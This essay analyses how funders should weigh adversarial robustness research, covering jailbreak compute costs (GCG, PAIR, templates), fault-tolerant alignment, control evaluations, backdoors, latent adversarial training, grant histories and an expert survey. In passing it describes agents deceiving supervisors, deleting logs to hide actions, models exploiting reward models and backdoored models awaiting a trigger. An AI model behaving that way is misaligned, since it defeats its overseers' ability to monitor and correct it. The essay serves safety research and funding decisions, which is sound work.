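Results for one attack may not hold for another. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation each attack on Qwen2.5 chat models needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the smallest and largest models, a 15-fold increase in size, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the ready-made templates. Those figures imply log-log slopes of about 1.1 and 0.4 with respect to model size. An attacker would choose the templates, which needed about 6% as much computation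 as GCG on the largest model.

Even the 20-fold increase is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from the extra compute a larger model needs at every step. With ten steps allowed, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the templates' rate fell only from 99% to 94%. A useful slope test should therefore use the cheapest attack that works and measure what the attacker pays, not just compute, because someone attacking a chatbot through a subscription doesn't pay for each calculation.

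### What each view favours

If the scale view is right, most of the best research will be useful only temporarily. Funders would pay for measurements of how robust each new generation of models is, and for filters and monitoring to protect models until they no longer need them. They would also fund research into failures that greater competence won't fix, such as those caused by unclear rules, or by a model that understands what its developer wants but does something else.

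The scale view would look wrong if models kept getting more capable while the easiest successful attack still took as little effort as before. Outsiders can't test this properly on commercial models, because companies rarely disclose how much safety training they do and may change it between releases. A better experiment would be to give the same safety training to open models of many sizes and attack them with increasingly capable AI systems. If the attackers' success rate stayed the same, scale would be helping attackers and defenders equally.

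The research view favours new training methods. Howe and colleagues suggest searching for harmful changes in a model's internal activity instead of in its text, which takes less computation and might improve the defender's slope. Better evaluation is also essential, since training against one attack can leave a model open to another. Ehghaghi's team compared a small Qwen3 model with a version given extra safety training. The extra training cut the success rate of the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have thought the model was safer in general.

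Two results could prove the research view wrong. If ordinary models became as robust as specially trained ones of similar capability, the special training would be unnecessary. If several well-run projects with large budgets failed to make adaptive attacks much harder, the permanence view would look more likely. A single failed project, such as Redwood's injury filter, wouldn't be enough. The Go programs' repeated losses count for more because their defenders tried several approaches.

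On the permanence view, developers should build systems that remain safe when one part fails. FAR.AI calls this fault-tolerant alignment and compares it to limiting a computer program's privileges so that a bug does less damage. Its simplest proposal is to separate the main system from the models that check it. The main system shouldn't be able to query those models, and developers shouldn't train on their results. Developers could also use several kinds of check and investigate if any one raises an alarm.

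A reward model is harder to separate, because training depends on its scores. FAR.AI suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and retraining it with the latest, corrected reward model. This method can tolerate a trick that fools the reward model once, as long as the same trick doesn't work again. If the two training runs produce systems that behave very differently, the first system may have been exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The drawback is the cost of repeating part of a very expensive training run.

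Dziemian and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents, with designs that limit what an agent can do and stop untrusted text from controlling its actions. Their results suggest that relying on the model alone is risky, because attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others. The permanence view is also a reason to prepare society for successful attacks, for example by repairing vulnerable software and improving pandemic response.

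The history of cryptography is a reason to doubt the permanence view. FAR.AI points out that codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for most of history, and in 1999 broke a standard introduced in 1975. Its replacement, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote in 2023. A similar record for AI would show that the permanence view was too pessimistic, but experts with large budgets and full knowledge of a general-purpose system would have to attack it for years without finding a way to cause serious harm. A few months without a published jailbreak would be much weaker evidence.

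Some work is useful on all three views. Independent testing with adaptive attacks would help believers in scale judge when temporary protection can end, help other researchers learn which training methods work, and help system designers identify which parts to distrust. Testing reward models against systems trained to exploit them is also useful. So is limiting agents' permissions, because even a fairly robust agent will sometimes make mistakes.

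### Choosing without knowing which view is right

A funder can compare these options by estimating how much good each would do if each view were true. The example below uses invented figures for the good done by a $1 million grant, in arbitrary units. It assumes a 20% chance that the scale view is right, 50% for the research view and 30% for the permanence view.

| Grant | Scale view (20%) | Research view (50%) | Permanence view (30%) | Expected good |
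|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary protection | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| New training methods | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Independent adaptive testing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Fault-tolerant systems | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |

New training methods narrowly rank first. If their value under the research view were 9 instead of 10, their total would fall to 5.0 and testing would rank first. Researchers seeking funding for a new method may well overestimate its value by more than one point.

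The ranking also changes with the probabilities. If the scale view stays at 20% and probability moves from the research view to the permanence view, testing overtakes new training methods when the research view falls below 47.5%, and fault-tolerant systems overtake testing when it falls below 40%. If the scale view gains probability instead and the other two keep their five-to-three ratio, testing takes the lead when the scale view reaches 25%, and temporary protection takes it at 60%.

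FAR.AI's 35% probability for "never solved" loosely matches the permanence view. Using it for that view leaves 65 percentage points to divide between the scale and research views. With the payoffs in the table, testing is the best choice if the research view gets between 5 and about 48 of those points. New training methods are best above that range, and temporary protection is best below it. A funder who accepted FAR.AI's odds and these payoffs could therefore choose testing without settling most of the argument about scale.

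That conclusion depends on testing being fairly valuable under every view, which is true only if someone acts on the results. Tests that companies ignore might deserve a 1 in every column. A large funder should also divide its money, since the tenth grant for testing would probably achieve less than the first grant for something else.

### Waiting for AI to do the research

A supporter of the research view could still argue against funding the research now. FAR.AI expected AI to make robustness research cheaper by automating part of it. If that happens soon, a donor who waits could fund much more research with the same money.

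How long to wait depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose that a project costs $C$ today and takes people $d$ years, and that in $t$ years AI could do the same work almost immediately for $C/g$. Starting now buys $t-d$ years of extra protection. If the defence would prevent $h$ dollars of harm a year, starting now is better when

$$h\,(t-d)>C\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

If a one-year defence project costs $2 million today and would cost $500,000 with AI, waiting saves $1.5 million. If AI can do the work three years from now, starting today gives two extra years of protection, so the defence has to prevent at least $750,000 of harm a year to be worth it. If AI can do it 18 months from now, the defence has to prevent harm at a rate of at least $3 million a year. If AI can do it within a year, the human project finishes too late to help. Short timelines weaken the case for slow human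 research, unless the work also helps the AI systems that will take over the research.

The harm from a missing defence will probably grow as models improve, however, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards will have the help of a more capable model, and the jailbreak will impair that model less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks and found that they reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by an average of 33.1%. The more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible.

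Waiting is even riskier for misalignment. A company that wants AI to solve robustness must first train a system good enough to do the research, probably using the vulnerable reward models it hopes to replace. If training with those reward models has taught the system to make its results look better than they are, people might accept a defence that doesn't work.

AI may also speed up attacks before it speeds up defences. An AI system can run thousands of attacks and keep the ones that work, but it can't confirm in the same way that a defence has no weakness. A donor who expects AI to do most of the research could therefore fund difficult, partly secret robustness tests now, so that people have some way to tell whether the defences AI develops work.

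## What funders, experts and researchers have chosen

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest. Like everyone else, it has had to choose what to fund without knowing how much more robust larger models will be. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it began by paying academics to study adversarial robustness in general. By 2025 it was more interested in models that misbehave when nobody is attacking them.

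### Early grants to universities

Open Philanthropy made one of the early grants, a $100,000 gift to Stanford for work by the computer scientist Dan Boneh and a PhD student, Florian Tramèr. It explained that machine learning security examines how models perform in the worst case, and considered this a promising way to make sure they do the right thing in general. It also made the gift partly because it thought Tramèr was a very strong student.

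Open Philanthropy then supported a series of academics, usually describing the purpose as research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Lead researcher | University | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
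| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

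These ten grants total about $4.5 million. At least five were for three years. A three-year grant of $330,000 provides $110,000 a year, which might pay for one PhD student and some computing.

Academic grants can also be slow to turn into research. According to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University*, Xiao's grant dates from August 2022. When Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, more than halfway through the three-year grant, $180,707 of the $200,000 was left to transfer.

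Open Philanthropy didn't include adversarial robustness in its main call for alignment research proposals at the time. The *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, offered up to $1 million per project in four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. A researcher studying how models exploit their reward signals could have applied under the first, which listed reward hacking among its risks, but someone designing a defence for image classifiers would have had to approach the funder separately.

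### Why the 2025 call starred jailbreaks

Three years later, adversarial research was much more prominent. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. It starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund. Four of them were in its adversarial machine learning group: jailbreaks, alternatives to adversarial training, backdoors, and control evaluations, which test whether a system stays safe even if the AI inside it is trying to sabotage its developer.

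Open Philanthropy's main worry, however, was that AI systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), shows how much this worry affected the kind of jailbreak research it wanted.

Most jailbreak studies involve a deliberate attacker. Open Philanthropy would consider such studies, but it cared more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident, and described this as an interest in safety more than security. For example, an AI agent with an ordinary office task might start deceiving its supervisor without being asked to. One project it suggested was to search records of agents' real work for such cases, after removing any deliberate attacks.

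Another suggestion was to look for inputs with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. Ordinary requests have low perplexity, while the meaningless strings that some automated attacks produce have very high perplexity. But a politely worded jailbreak can look as ordinary as an innocent request, so perplexity alone would be a poor way to separate accidents from attacks. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to work out better definitions.

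Deliberate jailbreaks still provide evidence about alignment. If a company has trained a model never to help anyone build a bomb, and an unusual request gets it to help, the company can't reliably make its models follow a rule. The company would presumably use similar training to stop a more capable model from sabotaging the company itself. Open Philanthropy was therefore more interested in behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid than in borderline cases. It also cared more about rules that developers train into a model than about rules written in a prompt, so it gave most work on prompt injection a lower priority.

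Proposals also had to concern "competent violations", in which a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively over several steps or in varied situations. For example, an agent might delete a log to hide what it did, and find another way if its first attempt fails. Deleting the wrong file after misreading an instruction would be a mistake instead. Open Philanthropy applied the scale view only to mistakes, expecting them to become rarer as developers made their models more capable, so it saw less need to fund research on them.

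That expectation is reasonable for accidents but less convincing when something is searching for the mistakes. KataGo played far better than any human, yet it kept failing to protect a ring of stones. Reward models have the same problem. A judge that marks "Solution" as a correct answer isn't pursuing a forbidden goal, but a model in training can exploit its mistake thousands of times. A strict focus on competent violations would therefore exclude some of the robustness research that matters most for misalignment. Open Philanthropy listed reward hacking of human oversight as a separate area but did not star it.

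Open Philanthropy also wanted more realistic tests. It had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks fake, for instance because it mentions someone called John Doe or an implausible website. If so, some published success rates exaggerate how easily attackers could misuse an agent in practice.

### Looking for alternatives to adversarial training

Open Philanthropy thought that adversarial training was a natural way to prevent a model's worst behaviour, but that in language models it generalised poorly and reduced general ability. As a further reason for doubt, the guide cites an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that researchers plant to make a model misbehave) and sometimes made them worse. Open Philanthropy wanted someone to check whether this result would hold under slightly different conditions.

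The alternative it discussed in most detail was latent adversarial training. Instead of searching for text that makes the model fail, this method changes the model's internal activity directly. If $h(x)$ is the activity in a middle layer when the model reads the text $x$, and $g$ is the rest of the model, training tries to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

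where $y$ is the response the developer wants and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. This is the worst-case loss used for images, except that the attacker alters the model's "thoughts" instead of its input.

Adversarial training on a model's internal states could help with a deceptive model that waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The adversary can't put those factors in a test because they aren't known, but it might be able to produce the internal state the model would be in if it had seen them. Training could then correct what the model does next.

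Choosing which internal changes to allow is difficult. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the search may miss the states behind rare but terrible behaviour, which could be far from anything in the training data. If it is too large, the search finds states that no real text could produce, and training on those is useless or may even do damage.

Open Philanthropy suggested, as one project, replacing the fixed limit with one that depends on how much the activity normally varies. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a limit of 1 in every direction allows a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second. A scaled limit would allow, say, two standard deviations in both.

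The guide mentions two other promising approaches. One uses a collection of harmful responses to train the model out of such behaviour, so nobody has to find the prompts that would cause it. The other trains the model to reason about how its developer's rules apply to each request before it answers.

A proposal in this area had to improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model. Filters and monitors around the model didn't count, because they have flaws too, and human attackers or the model itself might learn to get past them. This rule excluded the kind of defence that has since worked best against jailbreaks. One argument for the rule is that companies already pay for filters and have less reason to pay for basic research on an alternative. But a funder who wants results soon might see the rule as a bet on the harder problem.

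Applicants who preferred to work on monitors could propose a control evaluation, in which a red team controls a "misaligned" AI and has to complete an act of sabotage before a blue team catches it. Open Philanthropy pointed out that this makes the defenders' job much easier than preventing jailbreaks or prompt injection, where an attacker may need only one successful input. Control evaluations are closer to Greenblatt's plan for misuse, which needed to catch the attacker only once.

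### How much of the money went to robustness

The stars show what Open Philanthropy hoped to fund, which may differ from what it funded. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on its technical safety team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. *Coefficient Giving*, a page by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, puts the 2025 total at more than $150 million. These totals don't separate robustness from other areas such as interpretability and control.

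The choice of topics also depended on who was available to judge them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 areas was biased toward subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important research. When Mendel wrote, the team had only three grant investigators. A colleague commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. Another commenter complained that most of the organisation's grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to fund the right people. An area may therefore receive little money because nobody on the staff can judge its proposals well.

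Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have repeated the technical call in 2026. It said in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, that it was moving staff time away from that call and toward looking for important gaps itself. MATS fellows on the technical team may help write parts of future calls. In the meantime, waiting for an open call may be a poor strategy for someone with a good robustness project. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 for computing and, after several conversations about more ambitious plans, received $1 million with a colleague to start work in software verification.

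FAR.AI is the clearest example of an organisation known for robustness whose funding also pays for much other work. It secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year, and hold three international workshops a year instead of two. Its research covers deception and safety cases as well as robustness.

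The best estimate is that part of the $30 million is robustness funding, but the announcement gives no budget for each activity. The full amount is more than six times the ten university grants combined. Excluding it entirely would leave out the organisation that built the first systematic comparison of companies' safeguards.

According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers, using a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Three of the four projects listed there are largely about robustness. Wenbo Guo is building automated attacks on language models, and Ashwinee Panda is trying to protect their alignment against jailbreaks and harmful retraining. Tramèr, now at ETH Zurich, is working on prompt injection, poisoned training data and model theft. Open Philanthropy has therefore funded Tramèr twice, the second time through FAR.AI.

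Other funders have mostly preferred related subjects. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched a $10 million AI safety programme that made 27 grants in 2025, according to the funder bulletin. The first aim of its next call, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, is to understand why models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, under pressure or in long interactions. An adversarial study could fit that description, but so could many studies without an attacker. Schmidt Sciences also supports Adam Gleave through a fellowship. His project will create models with sophisticated hidden behaviours, then develop tools to find and remove them, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. The methods are meant to help against both deliberately planted backdoors and accidental misalignment.

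The AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, shows how far a funder's final choices can differ from its requests. In its *AISF Biosecurity RFP* (2024), the fund asked for ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge that would withstand adversarial prompts and retraining, and for open-weight models whose safeguards would be hard to strip out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that received more than $5 million in total, after several calls drew over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, none of the projects is about either subject.

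Only two of the 11 grants are clearly for adversarial work. FAR.AI is measuring what the fund calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models, and the company Faculty AI is automating attacks that test for biological risks. If all 11 grants were the same size, these two would total about $900,000. Several others pay for measurements of how much AI helps with hacking or other dangerous tasks. The fund may have received few good proposals on defences, or its reviewers may have thought measurement was more urgent.

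Governments and companies also offer money on similar terms. fundsforNGOs describes a 2025 call from the Alignment Fund for ways to reduce risks from misaligned AI, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to cloud computing. Robustness research would qualify if it addressed misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute also pays for robustness work by employing people who attack companies' safeguards and help improve them, and this spending would not appear in a list of grants. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, invites work on identifying hazardous training data, which could help protect open-weight models after their release.

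### What surveyed experts thought

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), invited 515 people to rate research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs worked in universities, and most of the others in companies or nonprofits.

The survey divided the field into 105 areas. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about, then rated areas within them from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

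O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise". They left out 29 areas with too few ratings, including the robustness of vision systems, and ranked the other 76. These are the areas closest to adversarial robustness:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
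| Defending against poisoned data and backdoors | 36 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Adversarial training for alignment | 42 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Robustness to small adversarial changes | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Ranking 51st and 65th is weak evidence that experts would spend the money elsewhere, because four raters are too few to support such precise rankings. Jailbreak defence would have ranked about 37th if one rater had given it one more point on each scale, and about 21st if two had. If one rater had given it one point less on each, it would have ranked 61st.

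The sampling error is also large. If experts' opinions typically differ from the average by about one point, the mean of four ratings has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. So if an area's mean importance rating is 3.75, the true average across the profession could plausibly be 3 or 4.5. The top rankings are uncertain too, since the highest-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities, had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

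Comparisons within a category are a little more informative. Jailbreaks, small adversarial changes, poisoned data and control were all in the robustness category and had four raters each, so the same four people may have rated them. Jailbreak defence and control were 36 places apart, but their ratings differed by only five points in total, four of them for tractability. The raters thought the two problems were about equally important but that $10 million would achieve more on control. This fits Open Philanthropy's observation that defenders have an easier job in control evaluations.

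The raters had also chosen robustness as a subject they knew about. If people tend to favour their own field, experts in general could rate robustness even lower. But people who have spent years watching defences fail may be more pessimistic than outsiders.

The tractability statement is about a fixed sum of money, so it already partly accounts for neglectedness. If a funder lowered the score again because robustness has many papers, they would be counting some of that neglectedness twice. The two-year limit also favours measurement over slow research on new training methods. The ratings show how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much good they expect. Two people could both "strongly agree" that solving a problem would significantly reduce risk, even if one expected it to prevent ten times as much harm as the other did.

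The survey combined jailbreaks with prompt injection, although a defence against one may do little against the other. It also placed robustness problems in several areas with other names. For example, the experts ranked monitoring fourth, and they presumably wanted monitors that would still work when an agent tried to fool them. Nine raters scored monitoring and largely agreed, so its high rating is more reliable than the low rating for jailbreak defence.

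Finally, the responses are nearly two years old. They predate most of the published evidence on layered safeguards, which might raise the tractability rating today. They also mostly predate companies' reliance on those safeguards to justify releasing their models, which might raise the importance rating. The survey is weak evidence that a few specialists preferred monitoring and control in early 2025, and it provides very little evidence about whether another $1 million for robustness would be well spent now.

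### Robustness as a way into safety research

Funding a topic also affects who joins the field. Robustness is unusually accessible to academics because thousands of them already know its methods and can publish their results in ordinary machine learning venues. A professor who studies attacks on image classifiers could switch to attacks on reward models without learning a new discipline. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do valuable work, and it offered start-up funding for new academic labs.

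Researchers may change the description of their work more than the work itself. Suppose a lab gets $330,000 for a project and would have done 80% of it anyway with other money. The grant directly adds only a fifth of the project, so at that rate a full project's worth of extra research would cost $1.65 million. The rest of the grant frees up money for the lab's other work, which may have nothing to do with safety. A grant that persuades the lab to stop working on tiny changes to photographs and start testing reward models is much better value. Funders could ask applicants what they would do without the grant and choose those whose plans would change most.

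In 2023, O'Gara thought too much of the AI safety field was concentrated on interpretability and on using AI to help people supervise AI, and that these areas couldn't absorb 10,000 researchers as the field grew. O'Gara wanted courses and research agendas to include robustness, because it could attract people who might never work on interpretability.

This is a good argument for keeping robustness open as an option, but it doesn't show that the field is short of robustness researchers now. O'Gara's figure of 5 or 10% of safety research was an upper limit rather than a target. If 100 or more people work full-time on language-model safeguards, as estimated, they already make up at least 10% of a field of 1,000, but perhaps only about 1% of a field of 10,000. The share also depends on whether company employees count as safety researchers. Mendel's team expected to give $140 million in 2025,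 and 5 to 10% of that would be $7–14 million, more than the ten university grants combined.

A growing field also needs people who can supervise newcomers. Tramèr went from PhD student to leading a project at a university, and can now train others. A funder who pays only for urgent projects may get useful results this year but have too few experienced researchers in five years. That shortage would matter less if AI takes over much of the research before then.

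### Universities, companies and nonprofits

The best place to work depends partly on the access a project requires. Latent adversarial training requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually offer through an API. Academics can do this research on open-weight models, but they can't use those models to test how well a company's secret filters and account monitoring work together.

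Universities also have less computing power than AI companies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to leading models for outside researchers, and several funders now offer similar support. Griffin (2026), in *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*, reports that applicants could request computing power as well as grants of up to $1 million for focused projects, or $1–5 million or more for larger collaborations. Open Philanthropy would pay for access to commercial models and said it could approve some of these grants more quickly.

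Access to a company's models doesn't always last as long as the research. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* provides up to six months of model access and support, which is enough to test a specific defence. But a PhD takes several years, and a student may need to repeat the experiments after the company has changed its model. Student projects therefore work better if most of the research uses open models and only the final test requires a closed one.

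A developer is probably the best employer for someone who wants to improve safeguards that millions of people will use soon. Its staff can see real attacks, test changes on actual traffic and put a successful defence into the product. But the company decides what they publish and may move them to a more commercial problem. It might also have hired someone almost as good, in which case the newcomer adds only the difference between the two, unless they also persuade the company to take safeguards more seriously.

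A nonprofit can compare several companies and publish results that embarrass them, so it is a good place to work on independent testing, which companies have little reason to fund. FAR.AI's planned expansion suggests that there are jobs in this work, although some of the new positions will be in other subjects. However, nonprofits depend on grants and on access that companies can refuse, and a researcher may have to spend a lot of time obtaining both.

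Universities are better for slow or unfashionable ideas, and for training students. They would suit someone studying whether a new kind of training can prevent competent violations, or why defences that work against one attack fail against another. Government institutes can get unusual access to companies' systems without depending on the companies' sales, but they may have to keep important findings secret.

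### The shortage of people who can judge proposals

A robustness researcher could also become a grantmaker. Coefficient Giving said in a 2026 hiring post that it planned to give around $1 billion that year to AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophes, and that its "biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." Its grantmakers were each responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker working on AI would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

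Both posts were written to attract applicants, so they may overstate the work's importance. But there is other evidence of a shortage. Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration when offered the job, and FAR.AI's grant programme accepted only researchers nominated by experts because it had too little capacity to evaluate others.

A grantmaker's personal effect is worth much less than the money they handle, since colleagues might have approved many of the same grants. If a grantmaker with experience in robustness oversees $10 million a year and makes it 10% more useful than it would otherwise have been, the improvement is worth about as much as an extra $1 million in grants, which could pay for several researchers. The effect is far larger if the organisation would have left the whole sum unspent for lack of staff.

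Coefficient Giving already has some expertise in robustness because Max Nadeau, one of its technical programme officers, used to research it, along with interpretability. MATS fellows who join the team may write assessments of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and interview outside experts. In robustness, the hardest part of that job is recognising a defence that only looks strong. Someone who has spent years breaking defences may be better at this than someone who has spent years proposing them.
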